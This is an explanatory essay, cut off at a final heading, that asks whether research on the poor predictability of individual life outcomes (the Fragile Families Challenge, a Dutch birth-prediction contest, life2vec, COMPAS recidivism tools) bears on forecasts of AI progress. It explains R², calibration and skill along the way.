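# Do the limits on predicting individual lives apply to forecasts of AI progress?

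## The argument from unpredictable lives, and the terms needed to judge it

AI forecasting means estimating how capable artificial intelligence systems will become, when, and with what effects. Forecasters extend measured trends, poll researchers, or estimate the probability of a particular event, such as the arrival of a machine that matches human experts. Another line of research, in sociology and computer science, measures how well anyone can predict what will happen to individual people, such as a child's grades, a family's eviction, or a defendant's next arrest. Its results have been discouraging, and some people conclude from them that nobody can forecast AI either.

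The strongest version of the argument starts with the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). In it, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American families would turn out. They had thousands of facts about each family, modern machine learning, and some two thousand similar families to learn from, yet the best of them barely beat a formula with four variables. The future of AI depends on how researchers, firms, investors and governments react to one another, and on discoveries that nobody has made yet. On this argument, that is at least as complex as one family's life, and there is only one run of it to study, so if prediction fails for families, it should also fail for AI.

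The argument depends on a further premise, rarely stated, that predictability falls as complexity rises, whatever is being predicted. Deaths in a country of ten million people, about 1% of whom die each year, provide a test. Nobody can say with any confidence whether a particular 50-year-old in ordinary health will die next year, but a statistician who expects about 100,000 deaths will usually come close. If the deaths were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by only about 315 either way (the square root of 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). Real totals vary more, because a bad influenza season affects many people at once, but they are still far more predictable than any one life. The essay *What Statistics Can and Can’t Tell Us About Ourselves* compares this to a gas, whose molecules nobody can track individually but whose disorder averages out at larger scale.

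By any ordinary measure the country is more complex than the 50-year-old, since it contains that person along with everyone else, the hospitals, the roads and the viruses. Yet its death rate is easier to predict than that one person's death, so the premise that complexity makes things harder to predict is false as a general rule. This does not show that predicting AI progress is like predicting a death rate. It may well be more like predicting the 50-year-old's death, and the question is what would make it so.

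Researchers who study the limits of prediction have a list of candidates. In Salganik and Narayanan (2024), in *Limits to prediction*, notes for a course the two taught at Princeton, the obstacles include:

- small differences that grow over time, as in weather;
- success that breeds success, as with bestselling books;
- strategic behavior, as when a country that sees a war coming takes steps to avoid it;
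- inputs that nobody measures, such as how readily a particular landlord evicts;
- too few cases to learn from;
- relationships that change, as responses to epidemics did after covid-19.

Complexity matters in this list mainly because a more complex phenomenon takes more examples to learn, which makes a shortage of cases more limiting. That is the sound part of the missing premise. Telling cats from dogs in photographs is also complex, but Salganik and Narayanan see no significant limit there, because the photograph holds all the information needed and examples are practically endless.

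Another weakness of the premise is that it ranks subjects by how predictable they are. Salganik and Narayanan, who helped produce the evidence on lives, call straightforward numerical comparisons between domains meaningless. If book sales turned out to be more predictable than film revenues, the cause might simply be a difference in the data that publishers and studios collect. Narayanan has given up on ranking domains, while Salganik still hopes it will become worthwhile. The Fragile Families paper also limits its finding to "only one setting", with six outcomes, one study and one group of people.

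### Terms for judging a prediction

A *prediction task* consists of a stated outcome, the information available beforehand, the time gap between the two, and the cases to learn from. Predicting how children turn out becomes a task once it is narrowed to, for example, predicting grade averages at age 15 from surveys that end six years earlier, after studying 2,000 children whose grades are known. Changing any part changes the difficulty, so a sentence like "lives are unpredictable" is shorthand for a claim about particular tasks.

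*Holdout data* are cases kept from the people who build a model and used only to score it. With 1,000 records, an organizer might release 800 and keep 200. A model that memorized the 800 would be right about all of them and useless on the other 200, so only its score on the 200 shows how well it predicts new cases.

*R²*, measured on holdout data, is a scale on which 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The formula is

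R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average of the training cases)

Suppose three children in the holdout data have grade averages of 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, and the average among the training cases is 3.0. Guessing 3.0 for everyone gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. A model that predicts 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 has a total of 0.5 and an R² of 0.75. One that predicts 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 has a total of 1.62 and an R² of 0.19. This second model predicts nearly the same grade for the weakest and strongest students, and its R² is about what the best Fragile Families entries reached for grades. R² has no lower limit, and a model that reversed the order by predicting 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0 would score −3.

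Whether 0.19 is a bad score depends on what one expected. Narayanan and Salganik (2020) recall in *Limits to prediction*, the notes for the first edition of their course, that when they were planning the course, Salganik was surprised by how low the contest's scores were. Narayanan was puzzled by his surprise because he had no prior idea of what the scores should be.

A *baseline*, a deliberately simple rule that a better method should beat, gives such expectations a reference point. In the country above, the rule "everyone survives the year" is right 99% of the time. *Skill* is the improvement on the baseline, and it can differ greatly from accuracy. A model that is right 99.2% of the time cuts the baseline's errors from 1 in 100 to 0.8 in 100, a reduction of one fifth. A racing tipster who names the winner in 30% of ten-horse races is far less accurate, but a random pick wins only 10% of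 the time, so the tipster cuts errors from 90 in 100 to 70, a slightly larger reduction. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes the same point about forecasting contests, noting that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is no achievement. R² also measures skill, with the average as its baseline.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 10 of every 50 events given a 20% chance will happen. The Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, recommends charting a forecaster's stated confidence against how often the events happened.

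Calibration is useful, but a calibrated forecast can be uninformative about individual cases. Suppose 60 of 1,000 families will be evicted. A forecaster who gives every family a 6% risk is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish one family from another, and its R² is 0. Another forecaster gives 100 of the families a 40% risk and the other 900 a risk of about 2%. If 40 evictions occur in the smaller group and 20 in the larger, this forecaster is also calibrated, and the forecast is much more informative. Its R² is about 0.23, well above the roughly 0.05 that the best contest entry reached for eviction. Even so, 60 of the 100 families marked as high risk keep their homes, and a third of the evictions happen to families marked as low risk.

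The converse matters for AI. Calibration shows up only across many forecasts, so a lone probability attached to a lone event cannot display it.

### "AI cannot predict people" and "people cannot predict AI"

These two claims sound alike and are often made together. *AI Snake Oil*, an episode of Tech Policy Podcast with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, covered both the chaotic nature of human beings and the incoherence of precise odds of AI-caused doom. Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In an extract published in Princeton Alumni Weekly as *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, they write that predictive AI "will likely never work" because human behavior is so hard to predict. That claim is about using AI to predict a person's future, whereas doubting that machines will match experts by 2030 is about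 predicting AI itself, which a person may do by extending a trend on a graph.

The two claims also use "AI" to refer to different technologies. In Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil*, an interview about the book, Kapoor said that predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applicants and defendants, rests on decades-old tools, while generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, has improved at an impressive rate every year. Stagnation in credit scoring is therefore no evidence about how chatbots will progress.

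The claim about people's lives also does not depend on how skilled the predictor is. In the *AI Snake Oil Exercises and discussion prompts* (2024), which accompany the book, "limits to prediction" means limits in the phenomenon itself, whether a person or a machine does the predicting. This reading makes the claim about lives stronger, because a better model would not remove the limit. It also makes the claim harder to apply to AI forecasts, because a skeptic would have to show that AI progress itself has such a limit, and finding one in family life would not show that.

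The limits on predicting individual lives are still disputed. A team using Danish registry data trained a model on sequences of life events and claimed that it could predict individual outcomes accurately, explicitly contrasting this with the Fragile Families result. Narayanan asked his students whether they believed the claim, given that the team never ran the comparison (Narayanan (2024), in *Can advanced AI help predict the future*, another set of course notes). Forecasts of public events are a more active test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting, because they think people are already close to the *irreducible error*, the error left when cases that look identical in the data have different outcomes. In a spring 2026 tournament of about fifty questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, humans took the top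 two places and an AI system took third. Alexander judged the best humans and the best machines too close to tell apart. So AI systems can already predict some human affairs about as well as anyone, and if they stop at that level, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will have held up. Neither result would settle how far ahead anyone can predict AI progress.

### Three kinds of AI forecast

"AI forecast" is as loose a phrase as "predicting lives", and the skeptical arguments bear on its varieties quite differently.

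A *trend* forecast continues a measured series. Alexander makes one about AI systems that forecast. He estimates that in July 2026 the best of them scored about 31 on Metaculus's rating scale, against 36 for top professionals, and that machines were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would close the 5-point gap in roughly six months.

A *survey or panel* forecast pools the judgment of many people. Some surveys ask AI researchers for their estimates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments) also spent months trying to persuade one another.

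A *single-event* forecast gives a date or a probability for one occurrence. For example, Metaculus has asked whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, under a definition based on exam performance. The kinds of forecast can overlap, since a panel may forecast a single event. Judging such a forecast means assessing both the quality of the pooled opinion and whether anybody has a basis for estimating the event.

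Each kind can be laid out as a prediction task, next to one from the research on lives:

| Forecast | Stated outcome | Information beforehand | Time gap | Cases to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life outcome | A child's grade average at 15 | Surveys from birth to age 9 | About six years | About 2,000 other children |
| Trend | Rating of the best AI forecaster | Ratings to date | Months to a few years | Earlier points in the series; trend lines in other technologies |
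| Survey or panel | For example, the year a milestone arrives | Whatever the members know | Years to decades | Earlier forecasts by similar people |
| Single event | For example, parity before 2040 | Whatever the forecaster knows | Up to decades | Whatever past events the forecaster thinks comparable |

The life outcome has by far the most cases, and prediction still went badly. That is the most troubling fact for anyone defending AI forecasts. But the outcome in this row also differs from the one in the trend row, because a grade average belongs to one child while a rating summarizes performance over many questions.

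### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stand

Narayanan co-authored the Fragile Families paper. Kapoor took the course on the limits of prediction, and the book came out of that collaboration, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. Both reject numerical probabilities of human extinction from AI as a guide to policy, but they did not reach that position through the transfer argument.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, never cites the life-outcome results. Its case is that there are no comparable past events, no tested theory, and no way to measure a forecaster's skill at such questions. In their course, Salganik and Narayanan likewise call extinction "utterly unlike the other domains" because it could happen only once. The book also treats the subjects separately. The newsletter's chapter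 summary puts the difficulty of predicting the future in chapter 3 and the existential threat in chapter 5. According to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, chapter 5 argues that AI becomes general step by step, that new abilities will require slow learning from the real world, and that defenders will have AI too. These are expectations about the course of AI, so someone who holds them can't consider that course wholly unpredictable.

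The two are fairly comfortable with forecasts of technical progress. They describe predictions of AI milestones as more achievable and more meaningful than predictions of extinction. In the newsletter's AI as Normal Technology guide, they say that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. Their example is a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years. They found its account of the technology "eerily accurate" and its account of the social impacts mostly wrong in direction.

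Their view of those social impacts comes closest to the transfer argument. They write that such effects emerge from complex interactions between technology and people, and that no one knows what the effects will be even over the next three to five years. Complexity is a good reason for doubt here, but their conclusion is about what societies will do with AI and has little bearing on forecasts of what the systems will be able to do.

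## What the life-outcome prediction challenges found

### Six outcomes at age 15

The Fragile Families Challenge drew on a study that has followed American children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. By the age-9 round they were also interviewing the child and a teacher. Home visits from age 3 onward added vocabulary and reading tests, height and weight measurements, and notes on the house and neighborhood.

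Salganik and colleagues could run a fair test because, when they planned the contest, the age-15 answers existed but no outside researcher had them. Every team received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade average, the child's grit (a measure of perseverance), eviction, material hardship such as hunger or unpaid bills, a layoff of the main caregiver, and the caregiver's participation in job training. Teams had to predict the same six outcomes for the other half. They could check their predictions for part of that half on a public leaderboard, and the organizers kept the rest as holdout data until the contest closed in August 2017.

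All 160 teams had the same data and scoring rule and could use any method, so the low scores are hard to blame on one group's poor technique. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. R² is based on squared errors, which makes the improvement in typical error look larger than it is. An R² of 0.2 cuts the squared error by 20%, but it cuts the typical error, which is the square root, by only about 11% (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). An R² of 0.05 cuts the typical error by about 2.5%.

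The simple formula used three facts about the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education) and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. It did slightly worse than the best entry for each outcome and better than many of the other entries. The teams gained little accuracy from the other 12,938 variables.

The entries also resembled one another. For every outcome, the two most divergent entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Averaging many forecasts usually helps because their separate mistakes cancel, but here the teams made the same mistakes, so averaging brought no substantial gain. The size of an error depended mostly on the family and hardly at all on the method. Nearly all teams predicted ordinary grades well and unusually high or low ones badly.

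Rare events show the pattern most clearly. Suppose 6% of families face eviction and a model gives each family a risk of 6%. The squared error is 0.06², or less than 0.004, for a family that stays in its home, and 0.94², or about 0.88, for a family that loses it. Almost all of the error comes from the evicted families, for whom the prediction mattered most, and a model can reduce it only by telling those families apart from the rest beforehand.

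The 160 similar failures could mean that chance decides most of these outcomes, that the surveys missed something important, or that some two thousand families were too few to learn from. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that low scores show a limit on predictability only if the methods are varied enough and the data plentiful enough for the best model to come close to the best possible one, and no important facts are missing. They accept that the methods were varied. They doubt the rest, because the number of families was small next to 12,942 variables, and follow-up interviews with some of the families found influences that the survey had not recorded.

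Freiesleben and Zezulka also point to life outcomes that researchers have predicted much better, such as the hourly wages of people in their forties, where R² reached 0.53. Adolescence is a volatile age, and the families in the study were poorer and more marginalized than Americans in general. They conclude that the contest does not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable. It supports the narrower claim that predictions from typically available data will probably be poor, particularly for young and marginalized people.

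### Hundreds of outcomes at age 15

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection. In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues returned to the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset...* and predicted 484 outcomes from the age-15 round, nearly everything that made sense to predict. They left out questions that only some participants had to answer and others that would have been hard to interpret. The outcomes range from honors courses and breakfast habits to household income and whether the interviewer found the home dark inside.

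For each outcome, a program tried up to 340 combinations of data scaling, variable selection and model type, with many settings of each, for up to 15,160 models in total. With so many attempts, some will score well by luck. To guard against this, the researchers divided the families into five groups, picked the best combination using only four of them, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served once as the test.

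The median R² was 0.03, and 31% of the outcomes had an R² of zero or below. At the high end, ten outcomes had an R² between 0.49 and 0.63. Seven of those ten describe the teenager's height or weight. The others are the teenager's skin color, household income, and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent.

The researchers measured skill by subtracting the R² of a very crude baseline, a regression on the single variable most closely related to the outcome. These are some of the more predictable outcomes:

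| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the best procedure | R² of the one-variable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height, from measurements | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index, measured at home | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income in the past year | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Doctor has diagnosed asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
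| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Across all 484 outcomes, the median skill was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was 0.06. Height seemed to be an exception because its one-variable rule used the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, the two-variable formula also reached 0.62. Most of the outcomes in the table change slowly, and a model predicts them well largely because the surveys had already recorded something close to them.

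For 31% of outcomes, the one-variable rule beat the procedure meant to find the best model, even though the rule was one of the candidates. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of choosing among thousands of models with limited data. This is learning error, so some of the shortfall in these scores comes from the method and the sample size, not from the families.

The study was large enough for the researchers to compare types of outcome. Outcomes about only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about only the teenager. Outcomes that combine several answers about the same family, such as a hardship score averaged over 11 questions, had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. The researchers had expected this, because averaging should partly cancel the quirks of single answers. But the effect was modest, and many single questions were more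 predictable than the typical combined score.

Five of the Challenge's six outcomes appear in both studies, and the automated procedure predicted them about as well as the winning teams had, so its low scores on other outcomes are less likely to reflect a weak procedure. The results so far use 2,121 families, half of the sample. Cantrell and colleagues have set aside the other half for a final check after reviewers comment.

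### Who will have a child?

Two thousand families may be too few to predict life outcomes well, and a contest in the Netherlands tested whether a country's population registers would help. Its single outcome was the birth of a child, which the organizers describe as close to ideal for the purpose. Births are easy to define and well recorded, and demographers have studied their causes for decades. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results.

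The teams had to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to the end of 2020 from registers and a survey. The registers covered 5.9 million people and included income, jobs, education, addresses, marriages, and links to relatives, neighbors and colleagues, often going back to the 1990s. The survey had only 1,382 people whose outcomes the organizers knew, but it also covered health, values, relationship quality and, most importantly, whether and when people hoped to have a child. For the survey, 147 researchers submitted 69 valid models. A smaller group of teams submitted 11 for the registers.

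The main measure was the F1 score, a 0-to-1 score for yes-or-no predictions that combines how many real cases the model found with how many of its alarms were right. The formula is

F1 = 2 × (share of real cases found × share of alarms that were right) ÷ (share of real cases found + share of alarms that were right)

The best register model scored 0.59. Among 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child in the three years. The model would correctly identify about 96 of them, miss 54, and wrongly mark another 79 people as future parents. It would therefore find 64% of the actual parents, and 55% of the people it marked would have a child. The harmonic mean of those two rates is 0.59.

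The best survey model, with an F1 score of 0.76, was far more precise, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. But it identified only 66% of the people who had a child.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | About 4 million | 987 |
| Share of the holdout group who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| F1 of a simple demographic formula | 0.19 | 0.25 |
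| F1 of a rule based on stated intentions | Intentions not recorded | 0.64 |
| F1 of the best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of the simulated ceiling | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The best entries had F1 scores three times as high as the demographic formula, which used age, sex, education, partnership, and the number and ages of existing children. This comparison overstates the gain because an F1 score depends on the cutoff at which a probability counts as a yes. The winning register team tuned its cutoff to raise the score, while the organizers left the formula's at 50%, a poor choice for an event that happens to only 15% of people. On R², which needs no cutoff, the register winner scored 0.35 and the formula scored 0.15. That is still a clear improvement, and larger than was typical in the Fragile Families data.

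In the survey, the hardest rule to beat was a formula based only on people's stated intentions. It scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted models did better. When the organizers removed the questions about intentions and retrained the winning model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. A second strong model fell from 0.71 to 0.54, even though it could still use every other survey variable from the four previous years. Thousands of other variables evidently do not replace what people know about their own plans.

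The survey and register data had different shares of parents, which affects F1, so the organizers also compared the winning models on the same people. The register model still had a larger squared error than the survey model (0.12 against 0.09), even though it was trained on about 4 million people and the survey model was retrained for this comparison on only 1,688.

### More data, newer models

The organizers then retrained the winning models on samples of different sizes. With a sample as small as the survey's, the register model scored 0.50. Its score rose as they added people, but the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000, with nearly four million more still to add. The survey model's gains were already tapering off at about 1,000 people. If a shortage of cases had been the main cause of failure, the register model's score should have kept climbing.

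More cases helped a little. Adding the register model's predictions to a version of the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68. The organizers attributed part of this gain to additional variables and part to the size of the register, because predictions from a register model trained on only 500,000 people had added nothing.

Newer kinds of AI did no better than older ones. Both winning models were ensembles of decision trees, a well-established method that adds up many small yes-or-no rules. The winner on the register data used about 100 hand-picked variables and default settings. Another team trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of events, and it scored 0.57.

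So did a language model that a third team had fine-tuned (trained further) on short written biographies compiled from the registers. But each biography included a sentence giving a decision-tree model's prediction, and the team credits most of the performance to that sentence. A version without it did worse in the team's own tests. Satish, Hafner and colleagues report in a conference abstract on the same approach, *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, that the biographies alone let the model beat a simple demographic benchmark, and that adding the tree model's predictions improved its performance.

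The comparison was unequal because the registers sit in a secure computing environment with limited time on the specialized chips that large models need, and the language-model team had to shorten each person's life history to about three pages. One team that needed those chips never produced a working entry. More computing power might change the ranking, so the result does not show that language models cannot do this task. Five register entries, built in very different ways, scored between 0.55 and 0.59. The five best of all 11 entries also made errors on many of the same people, and all five missed 21% of those who had a child.

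The winning register model identified a smaller share of parents the later their child was born, with the steepest drop in the first months of 2021. People who gave birth in those months were already pregnant when the records stopped, and their circumstances often showed it. For someone whose child was born in late 2023, the records stopped two years before the pregnancy began.

### The simulated ceiling

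A perfect score was impossible because conception involves luck. To estimate how much, Sivak and colleagues built an artificial population in which they knew every relevant cause, so only chance made the outcome uncertain.

The simulation copied three facts about each of 1,231 real women from the survey: her age, whether she had a partner, and whether she wanted a child within three years. Each simulated woman who had a partner and wanted a child started trying at once. The simulation drew her monthly chance of conceiving and the age at which she would become sterile at random from published medical data, then gave each pregnancy a chance of ending in a live birth. Two women with identical records could therefore end up differently, for example one with a baby after ten months and the other with none after three years.

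In the simulation, people without a partner had no children. People who had a partner but didn't want a child had one only if contraception failed, which the researchers assigned at random. The frequency of these failures is the least certain number in the simulation. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but many of these result from using no contraception or using it incorrectly, and some of them may be predictable. The researchers therefore ran the simulation with different shares of births due to failed contraception. A share of 1% means about one accidental birth for every 100 planned births (100 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99), and a share of 17% means about 20.

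Finally, the researchers fitted a formula to the artificial population using the same three facts. Apart from chance, only those facts influenced the outcomes, so every error was due to chance. The formula's F1 score was 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers when there were few accidental births, and 0.86 and 0.88 when there were many.

The simulation divides the gap between the best models and a perfect score into a part due to the chance events it covers and a remainder. The best survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect score. Chance events account for 0.06 to 0.14 of that, leaving 0.10 to 0.18. The best register model fell 0.41 short, with a remainder of 0.29 to 0.37. Irreducible error of this kind is therefore real, but it is the smaller part of the shortfall for the registers. For the survey, it could be the larger part if many births are accidental.

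The leftover part includes luck that the simulation left out, as well as learning error and missing information such as health records and genetic data, so not all of it is room for improvement. Real people lose jobs, separate, fall ill and change their minds about children, but the simulated people never do, so the researchers think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate. However, some of the differences in fertility that they treated as luck might be predictable from better medical data, which would raise the ceiling. How far the models could still improve is therefore unknown. Over all the rounds of the survey contest, the share of actual parents that the more precise models identified rose only from 58% to 66%, compared with 83% to 99% at the simulated ceiling.

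The calculation was possible because medical researchers have measured how often couples conceive and how often pregnancies fail. It gives a limit on predicting births over three years. Grades and evictions would each need a separate calculation, and nobody has comparable measurements of the luck involved in them.

### Evidence that lives are more predictable

The most prominent challenge to the pessimistic findings is life2vec, the Danish model whose claim to accuracy Narayanan put to his students. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on day-by-day records of health care, jobs, income and addresses from 2008 to 2015, drawn from registers covering Denmark's six million inhabitants. They treated each life as a text, with events as the words. The model first learned to fill in missing events and recognize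 when events were out of order, and the researchers then trained it to predict particular outcomes.

The main test of life2vec was to predict who among people aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years after January 1, 2016. Deaths at these ages are uncommon and hard to foresee. The model scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well yes-or-no predictions match what happened. A score of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's score was 11% better than the alternatives. A second test was to predict how people had answered four questionnaire items about extraversion. Life2vec scored higher than an older type of neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two.

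The life2vec paper contrasts its results with the Fragile Families findings, and the contrast holds in one respect, since records of millions of people do contain a usable signal about early death. But a score of 0.41 is less than halfway to perfect prediction, and a model of adult deaths over four years cannot overturn a finding about teenagers' grades over six years. Life2vec beat life tables, a simple regression and two older kinds of neural network, but the alternatives it beat did not include decision-tree ensembles. When the Dutch contest compared a transformer of the same general design with such ensembles at predicting births, the transformer did slightly worse.

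A more recent model has a stronger record against decision trees. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans from a long-running household survey. They reasoned that a model trained on vast amounts of ordinary text has already learned, for example, how an apprenticeship relates to a vocational certificate, so it needs far fewer life histories than a model trained from scratch.

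In the main test, the model saw a person's history up to a random point and had to name the next event and the person's age when it happened. The researchers scored it on people it had not seen in training:

- It named the right type of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for a decision-tree ensemble.
- It got both the event and the age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%.
- When it had the right event, it missed the age by 1.15 years on average, against 1.78.

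The language model had a small lead in predicting which event came next and a large lead in predicting when. It also correctly predicted death as the next event in 29.8% of cases, about three times as often as the tree ensemble. A transformer trained from scratch on the same data did worse than the trees on all three measures, which supports the idea that knowledge from ordinary text is what helped the language model.

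These percentages are weaker evidence that lives are predictable than they appear to be. Predicting the next event is a different task from predicting whether a given person will be divorced or out of work in six years. Some sequences are nearly automatic. For example, the end of military service almost always follows its start. The researchers also filled in retirement at age 67 for people with no earlier retirement on record, so a model could predict those retirements by learning the rule. The tree ensemble had the same advantages, so the comparison between the two methods is still valid, but these advantages account for some of the accuracy of both.

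Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their model produces one future for each person, with no reliable measure of confidence. They consider it critical to fix this before anyone uses such a model to make decisions about individuals. Without probabilities, nobody can check the model's calibration.

Together with the Dutch results, this work makes it plausible that language models will extract somewhat more from life records than earlier methods did, especially where records are few. None of it comes close to making individual lives predictable in the ordinary sense. Nobody has yet run these models on all the outcomes that proved hardest in the Fragile Families data, so whether the gains would hold for them is still unknown. Cantrell and colleagues used only standard, widely available methods and say that how newer ones would perform in their setting is an open question.

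### Limits on what the contests measured

The researchers limit how far they generalize their findings. Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the time gap, the data source and the social group. Cantrell and colleagues note that social services often predict only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier than predicting six years ahead. They also note that their survey has fewer people but richer information than most government records. The Dutch organizers say their ceiling depends on current biological knowledge and contraceptive technology.

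Prediction was easier in the contests than it would be in real use, because the models learned from people who lived through the same period as the people they had to predict. In the Fragile Families data, both groups of children turned 15 in the same period, and in the Dutch data, both groups lived through the same three years. The examples therefore already reflected any change that affected everybody, such as a recession or a new benefit. Cantrell and colleagues warn that their scores may be too optimistic, because a model in actual use has to predict a later period, in which old patterns may no longer hold. Forecasters of AI progress always face this harder task, because no one has examples from the next five years.

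The contests were also harder than some forecasts because R² and F1 add up errors person by person, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. None of these studies tested a forecast of a total or a trend, such as the number of evictions in a city next year or the national birth rate in 2030. Sivak and colleagues treat forecasting national fertility, in which demographers extend past birth rates into the future, as a separate field.

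## What recidivism scores can and cannot tell

American courts have long acted on predictions about individuals. Judges and parole boards use recidivism tools, which estimate the chance that a person will offend again, in deciding on bail, sentences and release. COMPAS, one of the most widely used, starts with 137 questions for defendants after their arrest. Some ask whether a parent ever went to prison, or how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. According to the article *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS turns the answers into a score, labeled low from 1 to 4, medium from 5 to 7 and high from 8 to 10. Researchers check the scores by looking up which defendants the police arrested again within a set period, often two years.

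Most of the tools in use are weighted checklists. The Public Safety Assessment, which many courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one tool that relies on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### COMPAS against untrained people and a two-variable rule

The best-known test of COMPAS, Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), compared it with people recruited online. Dressel and Farid wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving each person's sex, age, current charge and criminal record. Each of 400 participants read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, so about 20 people judged each defendant.

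The participants were right 62% of the time on average. When the researchers pooled the answers for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, against 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that could be due to chance, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The crowd and COMPAS disagreed about 308 of the 1,000 defendants. Because the question was yes-or-no, exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. Combined with their accuracy rates, this implies that both were wrong about roughly 185 defendants. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about only 115 or so, which suggests that some defendants were hard to predict by either method.

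Dressel and Farid also built a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reported that it was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Since 48% of these defendants were arrested again within two years, always predicting no new arrest would have been right 52% of the time. Recidivism was therefore somewhat predictable, but the rest of the COMPAS questionnaire did not improve accuracy.

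Risk assessment researchers Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected to the study's design in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They pointed out that participants saw only facts known to be relevant, learned after every answer whether they were right, and could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%. A judge reads a lot of material, some of it irrelevant, and seldom learns what a defendant went on to do. They added that COMPAS was more accurate than the individual participants by a statistically significant margin, and that only the participants' pooled answers matched it.

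Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections by varying the conditions. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, using four sets of cases. Some participants got feedback after each answer and others got none. Some predicted common outcomes and others rare ones. In two of the sets, some participants also saw ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The researchers fitted a simple formula of their own to the same information. For the Broward County defendants, the shares of correct answers were:

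| | Any new arrest | New arrest for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| How many defendants it happened to | 48% | 11% |
| Always answering "no" | 52% | 89% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' formula | 68% | 89% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |

The results with feedback in the middle column closely match the original result. People did much worse in the right-hand column, especially without feedback, because they expected far too many violent arrests even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the true rate.

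COMPAS predicted violent arrests no better than the rule that nobody will be violent, but a tool can still be useful for rare outcomes if it ranks people well. Lin and colleagues tested this with another tool, the LSI-R, on a group of people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison or jail. When participants had the extra facts but no feedback, the half they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, hardly better than the 50% expected from a random half. The half ranked riskiest by the LSI-R contained 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by the researchers' formula contained 80%.

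This is good evidence that algorithms predict better than unaided people when conditions resemble a real court. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested it, but that the analyses agree that nobody is close to perfect. The reply did not overturn the finding that, in the Broward County cases, a simple formula using only the few facts shown to participants did at least as well as COMPAS.

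### A statewide check in New Mexico

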